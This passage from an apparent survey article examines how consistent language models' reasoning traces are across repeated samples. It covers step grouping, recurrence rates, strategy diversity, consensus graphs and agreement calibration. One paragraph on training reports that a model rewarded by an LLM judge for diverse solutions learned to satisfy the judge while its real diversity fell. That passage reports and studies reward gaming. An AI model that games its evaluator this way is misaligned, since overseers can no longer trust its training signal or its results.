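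In the first version of the global chain-of-thought pipeline, single groups often combined unrelated ideas. The researchers called this semantic drift and compared it to a word ladder, a puzzle that turns one word into a completely different one by changing one letter at a time. Banfi and colleagues also join everything connected by a chain of repetitions, but only within a single trace.

The revised pipeline required every member of a group to resemble every other member. It began with each chunk in its own group. At each step, it compared groups by the similarity of their least similar pair of chunks, one from each group, and merged the two groups that scored highest. It stopped when any further merger would have put two chunks with a cosine similarity below 0.75, a threshold the researchers set by hand, in the same group. In the example, A and B merge, but C stays out because its similarity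 to A is only 0.55.

The strict rule separates B from C, although their similarity is 0.80. Suppose 30 of 100 traces contain A, another 30 contain B and the remaining 40 contain C. Joining chains gives one step with a recurrence rate of 100 per cent, while the strict rule gives two steps with rates of 60 and 40 per cent. To repair such splits, the project used GPT-4o mini to judge which similar groups belonged together, and combined groups only if the model approved at least half of the possible pairings. Requiring approval of every pairing had proved too strict.

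Strict grouping still puts the "19 bits" and "20 bits" sentences in one group if every "19 bits" sentence has a cosine above 0.75 with every "20 bits" sentence. Separating them requires a comparison that distinguishes the numbers, such as a symbolic check or a judge.

The last stage is simply to count the responses that contain each step. If a model repeats a calculation four times in one response while checking its work, this should add only one to the count. Wrongly merging different steps raises recurrence rates, and wrongly splitting matching ones lowers them, so it is sensible to repeat the count with several cut-offs and read some of the pairs just above and below each one. If a step's rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent when the cut-off rises from 0.75 to 0.80, neither figure is a reliable measure of stability.

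### The same steps or the same approach?

Two traces can follow the same approach but share few steps. In the base-16 problem, two traces might both convert to decimal and then look for the nearest powers of 2, but one might convert by adding five powers of 16 and the other by repeatedly multiplying by 16 and adding 6. Nearly all their intermediate numbers would differ.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether common similarity measures can detect a difference in approach. They define two correct solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

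They first checked whether people could apply this definition. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, judged 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 competition-style problems. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs. Random guessing would have produced agreement of around 50 per cent, since about half the pairs used the same approach. Agreement was 91 per cent in algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability, so the idea of an approach is less clear in those fields.

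The authors settled the disputed cases themselves and compared the resulting labels with those of a judge, GPT-5.2. The labels matched on 85 per cent of the pairs. They differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed, but on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is therefore reliable when people agree, but its labels for disputed pairs are doubtful. The labels of a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched on 85 per cent of the pairs but differed on 7 of the 64 undisputed ones.

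The result also depends on the judge's instructions. With early versions of the prompt, the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or in how they checked the answer. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and instructs the judge to merge solutions when in doubt. This is reasonable, but with a different prompt the judge could count more approaches in the same solutions.

The standard measures did much worse. Correct solutions to a problem tend to restate the same conditions and use the same notation, whatever their approach. To measure this shared vocabulary, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of a problem's correct solutions that contained each word, then averaged these shares over all the words in the solutions. The median across problems was 61.2 per cent. On problems above the median, bigram overlap and cosine similarity were substantially worse at distinguishing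 approaches.

Rewording caused the opposite error. The researchers had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, for instance by rearranging an equation. These small edits pushed pairs with the same approach further apart than original pairs with different approaches. Also changing the presentation, say from compact to wordy, made little further difference.

The last test was whether a measure could identify which of two sets of four solutions contained more approaches. All five measures did reasonably well when one set contained a single approach and the other two, but much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. One of the five used a language model to summarise each solution as a list of steps, then matched the steps by their embeddings. In a related test on pairs of solutions, this measure was no better than counting shared bigrams. The approach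 labels in these tests came from GPT-5.2, so any mistakes it made in labelling also affect the results.

Embedding similarity between whole solutions is poor evidence that a model keeps using the same approach. How often steps recur and how often approaches recur are separate results, and a study should specify which one it reports.

### A score for responses with the same answer

Because a list of recurrence rates can be long, a single number for how similar the traces are is sometimes useful. Shukla and colleagues define one as part of a framework called the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which separates agreement on the answer from similarity among the traces that lead to it. They have planned a study on two collections of mathematics problems but have not reported any confirmatory results, so the formulas are still only a proposal.

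The score for the answers, called answer consensus, is

C = 1 − H / log(k), where H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of responses that give answer a, and k is the number of different answers, or 2 if there is only one. H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the responses are spread. Consensus is 1 if all responses agree and 0 if they are split evenly.

Suppose eight of ten responses answer 19 and two answer 20. With natural logarithms, H is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.500. Dividing by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.72, so the consensus is 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. This is much lower than the answer agreement of 80 per cent, and readers who saw only the consensus score could easily misinterpret it.

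The formula can also give a higher score when the responses are more scattered. If the two dissenting responses give different answers, say 20 and 18, then k is 3 and the consensus rises to 0.42, even though the majority is the same size as before. Answer agreement does not have this problem and is easier to interpret.

For the traces, Shukla and colleagues use only the responses that give the most common answer. They turn each trace into an ordered list of claims, with numbers, units and variable names in a standard form. They then align each pair of lists in order, at the lowest possible total cost. Matching two claims costs their entailment distance, and leaving a claim unmatched costs 1. Dividing the total by the length of the longer list gives a distance between 0 and 1. Stability is one minus the average distance over all pairs:

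D = 1 − [2 / (m(m − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

where m is the number of responses with the most common answer and the sum covers every pair of them.

Take three traces that all end in 19:

- Trace 1: each digit takes four bits; five digits take 20 places; the leading zero doesn't count; the answer is 19.
- Trace 2: each digit takes four bits; the leading zero doesn't count; the answer is 19.
- Trace 3: the number is 419,430; this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹; the answer is 19.

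For simplicity, let identical claims have a distance of 0 and all others a distance of 1. Traces 1 and 2 differ by one unmatched claim out of four, so their distance is 0.25. Traces 1 and 3 share only the last claim, so their distance is 3/4, or 0.75. The distance between traces 2 and 3 is 2/3, or 0.67. The average distance is 0.56, so the stability is 0.44.

The alignment keeps the claims in order, so the score also falls when traces present the same claims in a different order. Swapping two neighbouring claims in a list of ten gives a distance of 2/10, or 0.2, even if the order makes no difference to the argument.

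A low score does not necessarily indicate a problem either, because, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge, two distinct proofs can support the same answer. If ten traces split evenly between two fixed proofs with no claims in common, 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the stability is again 0.44. Ten traces that all differ moderately from one another can have the same score. The recurrence rates would distinguish the two cases, since each claim would appear in exactly half of the traces when there are two fixed proofs.

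## Which parts of an explanation recur, and which vary?

When a model answers the same prompt several times, it rarely repeats its exact wording, but it tends to use the same facts and a small number of approaches. The order of the steps and the amount of checking vary a good deal. No single study has measured all of this on the same responses. The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they can be compared only roughly.

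### Wording

Wording recurs more where the model is confident, meaning that a few tokens hold most of the probability, than where many tokens are plausible. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) picked 32-token passages of both kinds from correct and incorrect responses by two small Qwen models to moderately difficult mathematics problems. They then drew 64 continuations of the text before each passage. The first 32 tokens of these continuations overlapped by an average of 28 to 30 per cent at the confident points and 4 to 7 per cent at the uncertain ones.

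Wording that stays the same across responses can also be part of a repeated mistake. When the original response was wrong, continuations from the confident points reached the correct answer 7 per cent of the time with one model and 3 per cent with the other, compared with about 16 per cent for both models from the uncertain points.

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, compared whole explanations. They had OpenAI's o3-mini solve 100 Python programming tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort and write its reasoning as numbered steps. Explanations of the same task had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 based on short strings of characters, and about 0.74 to 0.76 based on words and pairs of words. The researchers interpret the higher figure as evidence that the logic stays the same while the vocabulary changes. The second measure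 doesn't support that conclusion, because it also counts words and cannot recognise a paraphrase.

The study also did not compare repeated responses at the same effort, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the effort setting rather than random sampling. Still, explanation quality hardly changed. Average human ratings for efficiency, logical consistency and completeness were all above 0.95 out of 1 at every effort level, and the model solved 46, 54 and 52 of the 100 tasks.

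### Individual steps

Researchers on the global chain-of-thought project grouped steps that had the same meaning across 1,000 traces per prompt, even when the wording differed. They tested this method on six puzzles they had written. One was how many holes the two halves of a bagel have after a vertical cut (the answer is none). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the traces for the bagel puzzle, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote those for the other five.

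Each group of matching steps is a node in a graph. For example, "2 divides product: yes" and "That's divisible by 2 obviously" belong to the same node. A line connects two nodes if a step from one directly follows a step from the other in some trace, so every trace is a path through the graph. The traces averaged 316 tokens, which the procedure reduced to 33 nodes. The graphs averaged about 29 kilobytes, 1/35 the size of the full text of the traces.

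The size of the graph is better evidence of repetition than the 33 nodes. About a megabyte of text can shrink to 29 kilobytes only if many traces share their steps. Cutting a trace into short pieces would give roughly one node for every ten tokens even if no other trace contained the same pieces.

The size of the graph does not determine how often any particular step recurs, because a graph of the same size could contain either some steps that appear in nearly every trace and many rare ones, or many steps that each appear in some of the traces. A drawing of 100 traces for a puzzle about siblings was dense and had no obvious structure.

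The kind of question also affects how much recurs. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, gave DeepSeek-V3 a published paper about simulating shop staff and asked 44 questions about it. They repeated this eight times, each time in a new conversation, and compared the answers by cosine similarity:

| Kind of question | Example | Average similarity |
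|---|---|---|
| Factual (one question) | What is the publication's reference? | 0.92 |
| Descriptive | Which data did the modellers use? | 0.75 |
| Evaluative | How good is the reporting? | 0.59 |
| Explanatory | Why did they choose these data? | 0.55 |

These were short answers rather than traces, and the cosine measures only how much their topics overlap. The pattern probably applies to steps as well, because a step that reports a fact from the prompt has little room to vary, while a step that gives a reason can draw on many possible reasons. The two questions with the least consistent answers were about why something was absent or unused, and papers often include little about that.

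### Can the recurring steps predict the answer?

If the nodes capture real patterns, they should help to predict where an unfinished trace is heading. To test this, the global chain-of-thought researchers took about 100 prefixes of random length for each prompt. They resampled from each prefix 150 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then estimated this share from the graph:

1. Turn the prefix into a sequence of nodes.
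2. In each of the 1,000 traces, find the stretch that best matches this sequence, with the shared nodes in the same order.
3. Give each shared node a weight of 1 − H, where H measures how mixed the outcomes are among traces that contain the node.
4. Take the 20 best-matching traces and calculate the share that were correct, with better matches counting for more.

A node's weight is 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the two outcomes, correct and wrong, among the traces that pass through it. H is 1 if half of those traces are correct and 0 if they all have the same outcome. If 90 per cent are correct, H is 0.47 and the weight is 0.53. Even a step that appears in every trace therefore gets no weight when half of all answers are correct. Predictions became clearly worse when the researchers gave all nodes the same weight.

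They measured the error of the predictions as

error = √(average of (predicted share − observed share)²)

The graph had the lowest average error across the six puzzles, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro when given 20 of the traces. It did much better than Gemini without traces, and better than a version of the procedure that compared embeddings directly instead of nodes. These last two were weak competitors, because guessing 50 per cent for every prefix beat both. For prefixes with true shares of 90 and 60 per cent, that guess is wrong by 40 and 10 points, which gives a root-mean-square error of 29 points. The researchers acknowledge that none of the methods performed very well.

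The results also depended on how settled the answer already was. When at least 90 per cent of the continuations had the same outcome, the graph and Gemini with traces did about equally well. When the outcomes were close to evenly split, the methods without nodes had the smallest errors, but only because they predicted between 30 and 50 per cent for most prefixes. The prefixes also came from the same 1,000 traces as the graph, which may have made the task easier than predicting new traces. The recurring steps seem to contain a little information about the answer, which remains after heavy compression.

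### Order and approach

In one variation of this experiment, the researchers compared a prefix only with the opening of each trace, instead of with any stretch of it, and the predictions became much worse. The same steps apparently often occur early in one trace and late in another. Requiring the matching steps to be consecutive did not make the predictions much worse, so short sequences may often stay intact while their position changes.

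To identify the approaches used for a prompt, the researchers gave a strong model about 100 of the prompt's traces and had it list the approaches, with keywords typical of each. Software then searched all 1,000 traces for these keywords and divided each trace into stretches that follow one approach. Each stretch had to last at least a couple of sentences, so brief mentions didn't count.

On the base-16 problem, this produced the two routes described in the first section and made it possible to count changes of approach within a single trace. The model changed approach four times in one trace, and another pattern contained six changes. The model often returned to an earlier approach to check its work.

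Switching between approaches within a response makes it harder to count how many responses use each one. If a trace starts with four bits per digit, switches to decimal and then goes back, it counts towards the recurrence rates of both approaches, so the two rates can add up to well over 100 per cent. It is useful to record separately which approach came first and which produced the final answer.

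The mixture also differs between models. On an algebra problem with two unknowns, many traces from gpt-oss-20b reached the final arithmetic and then returned to an earlier approach to check it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often switched between two approaches and, unlike gpt-oss-20b, never treated the unknowns as the roots of a simple quadratic equation. A description of how one language model solves a problem may therefore not apply to another.

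Traces with the same approach can reach different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which also merges sampled traces into a graph, defines a near miss as a wrong trace that follows the same plan as a correct one and agrees with it on most intermediate quantities. In the paper's example, a single arithmetic slip is enough to produce a near miss. Two correct traces in that example reach the same answer by different routes, one of which calculates in apples per child from the start.

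### How many approaches turn up in repeated runs?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the full range of approaches a model can produce. They chose 80 problems from American school mathematics competitions and sorted human solutions from an online community into 217 approaches. They then asked four leading models of early 2026 to solve each problem in several ways within one response.

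Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 different valid approaches, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. When asked for one solution, all four had answered at least 95 per cent of the problems correctly, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how many approaches it can produce. Together, the models also found 50 valid approaches that were missing from the human collection.

Together, the models found 97 per cent of the human approaches in algebra but only 72 per cent in geometry.

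To see whether one run was enough, the researchers repeated the experiment twice on 20 of the problems. Together, the models had found 144 different approaches after the first run, 167 after the second and 177 after the third, so the first run found 81 per cent of the total. More runs might have found others, but the third run added fewer than half as many new approaches as the second. After three runs, Gemini had found 39 of the 55 human approaches to these problems, more than any other model.

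Some of the apparent novelty could come from inconsistent labelling. If a coder gives the same approach a different label in the second run, the approach can look new. In a sample of cases where two AI coders had agreed on a label, human coders agreed with that label about 85 per cent of the time.

The prompt in this study asked for variety, so the results show which approaches a model can produce, but not how often each one would appear if users simply asked for a solution. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. They sampled 32 responses from a small Qwen model to each of 20 difficult competition problems and compared the correct ones with human solutions. The model found two of five human approaches on a geometry problem and one of four on a counting problem. Only correct responses counted, so the model had few chances to show a second approach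 on problems it rarely solved.

### Training can narrow the choice

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model writes many responses and receives a reward for good ones. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. Rewarded responses become more likely, so if one approach already works often, the model can come to use it instead of others.

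Lee and colleagues measured this on 150 problems with at least three workable approaches. Their measure, coverage at 16, is the average number of different approaches among 16 correct responses, with GPT-5.2 as judge. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on a separate set of harder problems:

| Training | 3B: accuracy | 3B: approaches | 7B: accuracy | 7B: approaches |
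|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| Reward for correct answers | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| Extra reward for varied text | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy rose sharply while the number of approaches fell by 22 per cent in the smaller model and 10 per cent in the larger one.

Coverage is not very sensitive to how dominant one approach is, so a small drop in coverage can reflect a large difference in how often each approach recurs. Suppose a model uses one approach in 90 per cent of its correct responses and another in 10 per cent. The chance that 16 responses include the rarer one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent, so coverage is 1.81, compared with 2.00 for a model that splits evenly between the two. A recurrence rate for each approach would show the difference between these models much more clearly.

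In the last row of the table, an extra reward for varied text kept the text varied, but the models used even fewer approaches. About 81 per cent of the gain in textual variety during the later part of training came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. A model whose wording becomes more varied may therefore become more uniform in how it solves problems.

Rewarding different approaches directly did not work for Lee and colleagues either. They used another language model to judge which solutions were different and based the reward on its judgments. The 3B model learned to produce solutions that the judge would label as different, but its coverage, as counted by GPT-5.2, fell to between 1.43 and 1.50.

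Other training methods have had more success, so how far training narrows a model's choice of approaches seems to depend on what it rewards. Hu and colleagues gave more weight in training to correct responses that used rare approaches. Their model found all five human approaches to the geometry problem and three of the four for the counting problem, although its coverage did not change on 16 of the 20 problems. Yeo and colleagues strengthened the reward at points in correct responses where the model was uncertain, and the penalty at points in wrong responses where it was confident. In 32 responses per problem, their model found 62 per cent of the successful approaches found by any of the compared models, against 52 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

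### Checking, backtracking and length

Models often express doubt about what they have written, or retract it. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examines this in 6,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The same model, with its thinking mode switched off, scored each line of a trace for how clearly the line went back on earlier reasoning. The score might be low for a quick check of a calculation and high for abandoning a whole approach.

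Backtracking was so common that its presence alone is weak evidence of whether a trace was correct. Lines with a score of at least 50 or 60 appeared in 77 to 84 per cent of correct traces and about 98 per cent of wrong ones. The first such line typically came earlier in correct traces, after 2,100 to 2,500 words, versus about 3,500 in wrong ones.

The difference was greater in the last twentieth of a trace, where 1 to 2 per cent of the lines in correct traces reached these scores, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in wrong traces. Backtracking also came in clusters, defined as two or more such lines with gaps of at most 500 words. Correct traces averaged 1.2 to 1.4 clusters and wrong traces 3.3 to 4.0. These figures combine all the problems, and difficult problems contribute more of the wrong traces, so part of the gap may come from difficulty. Comparing correct and wrong traces for the same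 problem would avoid this.

*TRACES* (2026), which labels each step by type, also finds that incorrect traces have a more varied mix of types and contain more loops. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that correct traces for the same problem tend to become more alike as they approach the solution, while incorrect ones often restart and differ from the others in their number of steps. An unusually long or short trace can therefore be a warning sign, but only when compared with other responses to the same prompt.

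Average length varies greatly between tasks. The AIME traces averaged about 9,000 words, while the puzzle traces in the global chain-of-thought project averaged 316 tokens. Long traces have far more room for detours and repeated checks, so the 35-fold compression may not apply to them. Length also varies between models on the same programming tasks, where Xue and colleagues found averages from 5.0 numbered steps for Qwen's QwQ to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

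### Four reasons why a step recurs

A step can appear in nearly every trace because the problem requires it. In the global chain-of-thought study, researchers asked gpt-oss-20b for the smallest value of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Some traces used calculus, while others completed the square or applied a standard inequality, but all of them included the observation that x and y must be equal.

The prompt may also supply the step. Another of the project's prompts described a software bug, gave two possible causes and listed two follow-up checks for each. The graph of the traces had the same branches because the prompt set them out. More commonly, a trace restates the question.

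A step sometimes recurs because training has made it habitual. Either of the two approaches to the base-16 problem works, so if a model nearly always converts to decimal first when the question does not mention decimal numbers, the likely reason is habit.

Finally, a step may be standard phrasing, such as "let me check" before a calculation or "therefore" before a conclusion. Such phrases can recur in almost any trace and carry no information about the problem. They can also reassure readers more than they should. Yeo and colleagues found that words such as "finally" and "confirm" were relatively frequent at confident points in wrong responses.

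Researchers can distinguish these reasons by rewording the prompt, giving it to other models or choosing problems that admit several methods. The most useful comparison depends on which two reasons are in question:

| Possible reasons | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Required or supplied by the prompt | Reworded prompts | A required step stays; a supplied one becomes rarer |
| Supplied by the prompt or habitual | Reworded prompts | A habitual step stays when the hint is gone |
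| Supplied by the prompt or standard phrasing | Reworded prompts | A stock phrase stays when the prompt no longer contains it |
| Required or habitual | Problems that admit several methods | A correct solution without the step proves that it is not required |
| Required or standard phrasing | Other models | Correct solutions need the required content, but not the phrase |
| Habitual or standard phrasing | Problems that admit several methods | A habitual step usually belongs to one method; a stock phrase appears with all of them |

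Different models learn from similar text, and some learn from each other's responses, so they can share habits and phrases. Even if every model includes a step, the problem may not require it, and one correct solution without the step proves that it doesn't. If several models use the same phrase, giving them an unrelated problem can show whether the phrase is a habit or comes from the original problem, because "let me check" will appear there too and "x equals y" probably won't.

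When Siebers and Frantz compared answers from four different models, descriptive questions again produced more similar answers than explanatory ones, with similarity scores of 0.67 and 0.47. The gap is therefore unlikely to be specific to DeepSeek.

Several reasons can apply to the same step. Finding out whether the step affects the answer requires an experiment on the trace itself, because none of these comparisons can show that.

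The cause of a recurring mistake can also be unclear. The sibling puzzle asks how many children are in a family where each boy has twice as many sisters as brothers, and each girl has one more sister than she has brothers. The correct answer is ten, six girls and four boys, but the most common wrong answer from gpt-oss-20b was seven. The model may have been repeating the answer to a well-known riddle in which each girl has as many brothers as sisters. But forgetting that a girl does not count herself as a sister also leads to seven.

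Changing one number in the riddle would distinguish between these explanations. If each girl has *two* more sisters than brothers, the correct total is 13. A model that counts each girl as her own sister would answer 10, while one that repeats the familiar riddle would still answer 7.

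## Does agreement on the steps tell more than agreement on the answer?

An answer has extra support when different methods lead to it, but a majority vote doesn't include this support because it counts only final answers. Shared steps can also be reassuring, because a slip in one trace is unlikely to appear in the others. Most attempts to use the traces reward shared steps rather than different methods.

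### Building one explanation from twelve traces

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, merge the traces for a question into one graph and choose the answer with the best-supported steps. They used four small open models from different families, each of which wrote three traces per question. The method has five stages:

1. A larger language model turns each trace into a list of steps and records which earlier steps each one relies on. The steps that jointly support another step are its premise set.
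2. Software groups similar steps from different traces by their embeddings. The language model then checks the groups, with instructions to keep claims with different numbers apart.
3. Each step receives a weight.
4. The answer with the highest weight wins.
5. Software starts from the winning answer and follows the strongest premise set at each step back to the facts. The result is the combined explanation.

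A fact needs no premises, so its weight is the share of traces that contain it. For any other step c, the weight is

W(c) = (share of traces that contain c) × (strength of its best premise set)

The strength of a premise set is the average weight of its steps. Suppose a step appears in 8 of 12 traces and has two premise sets, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3. Its weight is 8/12 times the strength of the stronger set, 0.5, which is about 0.33. This weight is used to compare answers and is not the probability that the step is true.

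The weaker premise set adds nothing to the score, so two independent methods do not reinforce each other. In an invented set of twelve traces for the base-16 problem, four convert to decimal and answer 19, three multiply five digits by four bits and then remove the leading zero, and five stop at 20. If each step relies only on the one before it, the weights are:

| Step | Share of traces | Strength of best premises | Weight |
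|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit takes four bits | 8/12 | none needed | 0.67 |
| Five digits take 20 places | 8/12 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| **Answer: 20** | 5/12 | 0.44 | **0.19** |
| Without the leading zero, 19 remain | 3/12 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| The number is 66666 in base 16 | 12/12 | none needed | 1.00 |
| In decimal it is 419,430 | 4/12 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ | 4/12 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
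| **Answer: 19** | 7/12 | 0.11 | **0.06** |

The wrong answer, 20, wins easily, although seven traces reach 19 by two different methods. Three of those seven also count toward 20 because they contain the multiplication that leads to it.

### Does the score find more correct answers?

Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks, which cover tax law, graduate-level science, medicine, formal logic and three kinds of story puzzle. Over three runs, it was 69.4 per cent accurate, compared with 69.0 per cent for a majority vote on the same traces. Two methods in which the models read one another's responses scored 69.5 and 70.3 per cent. The graph method used 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote, about half of them for turning traces into graphs. When a smaller model built the graphs, accuracy fell slightly below that of the vote.

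Nearly all of the small gain came from tied votes, which made up 5.3 per cent of the total. On these, the graph method was right 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for a random choice among the tied answers. The difference of 8.6 points is uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 16.9) and amounts to about 22 extra correct answers. The net gain over all 4,857 votes was 19, so agreement on the steps made no overall difference outside ties.

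The graph method did better than the vote in tax law, science and medicine, where it alone was right 58 times and the vote alone was right 33 times. The p-value is 0.011, but the test counts each question up to three times, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. On the other benchmarks the vote did slightly better, by 58 to 52. Correct traces about tax law shared 35 per cent of their steps, probably because they cited the same rules, compared with only 18 to 26 per cent in the story puzzles.

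The logic questions show the same weakness as the base-16 example. When the correct answer was "uncertain", the method overturned nine correct votes and corrected only one wrong vote. There are many ways to argue that a claim can be neither proved nor disproved, and the score is lower when the arguments vary.

The researchers also gave the method twelve traces from a single model, repeating this for each of the four models. The graph method was right and the vote wrong on 101 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. The net gain was 29 in 6,476 comparisons, or less than half a percentage point.

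A more direct test is whether traces with the correct answer share more steps than traces with the most common wrong answer. Where the graph method corrected the vote, traces with the correct answer overlapped 8.4 points more than those with the wrong one. Where it overturned a correct vote, they overlapped 6.4 points less. These two figures are weak evidence, because the method tends to choose the answer whose traces overlap more. On questions where the graph method and the vote were both right or both wrong, the difference was only 0.8 points. Traces that lead to a wrong answer apparently agree on their steps almost as much as traces that lead to the right one.

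### Finding the step where two answers part

The graph may be more useful to a reader than to a program that picks answers. In one tax case, the twelve traces split six to six over whether a statement about someone's tax followed from the law. Both sides began with the same facts, which appeared in 10 to 12 traces. The best-supported line of reasoning to the correct answer applied the right tax bracket and calculated the tax. The line to the wrong answer miscalculated 28 per cent of $33,217 (the correct result is $9,300.76). Only two traces shared that mistake, so the wrong answer received less weight. A reader can check that calculation without reading all twelve traces, but it does not explain how the other four traces reached the wrong answer.

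The graph can also help when its score favors the wrong answer. Another tax question depended on whether Alice was the child of a brother or sister of Bob, the taxpayer. Eight traces mistook Alice for the taxpayer and answered no, while four correctly answered yes. Both the vote and the graph method gave the answer no. Yet four traces contained the correct step about the family relationship, and only three contained the incorrect one.

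Eighteen graduate students compared the graph with a debate transcript and a set of twelve traces with a vote count. They had to find the main step behind the majority answer and the point where the other side diverged. Accuracy was similar, at 82 per cent for the graph and the traces and 79 per cent for the debate. The median time per question was 3.4 minutes with the graph, 5.1 with the traces and 4.4 with the debate. The time saved compared with the traces could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the students reported clearly less effort with the graph, and 14 of them preferred it. They did not have to judge whether the answer was correct, so the study does not show that the graph helps people catch mistakes.

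Some evidence also suggests that widely shared steps make a better argument. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each best-supported explanation with a random one from the same graph for the same answer, and chose the best-supported one 61 per cent of the time after adjustment for length.

A combined explanation may not describe how any model reached the answer. On one question, the winning explanation combined steps from all four models, and no single trace contained all of them. To learn what led to a particular response, a reader still has to examine that response's own trace.

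### Rewriting the trace or regenerating its ending

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the shared steps to write a new trace. Their method, CRAFT, samples five traces from one model and deletes steps whose vocabulary is unusual for the group. It then merges the traces into a graph, removes weakly supported connections between steps, and has the model write a new trace that follows the graph.

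CRAFT gives a connection a weight of at most 1 in each trace that contains it and 0 in the others, then removes the connection if its average weight is below 0.3. If only one of five traces contains a connection, the average cannot exceed 0.2, so CRAFT always removes it. It could easily remove a correct but rare step this way, such as removing the leading zero.

With GPT-5.4-nano, CRAFT solved 63.2 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 57.6 per cent for majority voting and 44.1 per cent for a single ordinary trace. In another experiment, CRAFT solved 60.6 per cent when it started from five traces and 58.1 per cent when it started from only one. A single trace can't be compared with others, so most of the improvement over an ordinary trace must come from reorganising and rewriting it rather than from combining steps. Across two models and four datasets, using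 five traces instead of one added an average of 2.4 percentage points.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, use the traces to weight votes on the answer without comparing any steps. They keep the first three quarters of a trace, have the model generate the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. If it does, that answer gets a full vote. Otherwise, the old and new answers each get a smaller vote, which is one eighth in one version of the method.

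In tests of five reasoning models on four benchmarks, the models reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. The gap varied a good deal. On difficult science problems, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 66 per cent of its correct answers and 22 per cent of its wrong ones, while a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model reproduced 45 and 38 per cent.

A simple case with only two possible answers shows why this helps. Let π be the share of traces with the correct answer, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which correct and wrong answers return. When an answer changes, both answers get the same small vote, so these votes cancel out. With enough traces, the correct answer wins if

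π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

If the return rate is 66 per cent for correct answers and 22 per cent for wrong ones, the correct answer wins when more than 25 per cent of traces give it, compared with more than 50 per cent in an ordinary vote. In the median case, the method matched the accuracy of a majority vote over many traces while using 4.6 times fewer tokens.

Regenerating the last quarter of a trace cannot remove a mistake from the first three quarters. If the earlier steps wrongly multiply five by four to get 20 bits, many of the new endings will probably repeat the error. On problems from the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b reproduced its wrong answers 62 per cent of the time.

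### How much confidence does agreement justify?

Users often treat agreement among a model's answers as a measure of confidence. This measure would be well calibrated if answers with 80 per cent agreement were correct about 80 per cent of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to AIME problems and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Answers with more agreement were correct more often, but the correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

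On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. High agreement can therefore reflect a model's general tendency to repeat itself.

Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56 per cent of them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to help, reducing the share of wrong answers among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement cases from 39 to 28 per cent.

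These models date from 2025 and do not write long traces by default. In a smaller test of newer Claude models, with ten responses per question, high-agreement answers were wrong 20 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Opus 4.7. A few of the official answers may be mistaken, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, 80 per cent agreement is clearly a more reliable sign of a correct answer for some models than for others. Anyone using it as a threshold should first test the model on similar questions with known answers.

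*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the worst case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Among older Qwen and Llama models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A common measure of disagreement between samples did no better than chance at distinguishing the repeated errors from correct answers.

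### Twelve samples are not twelve witnesses

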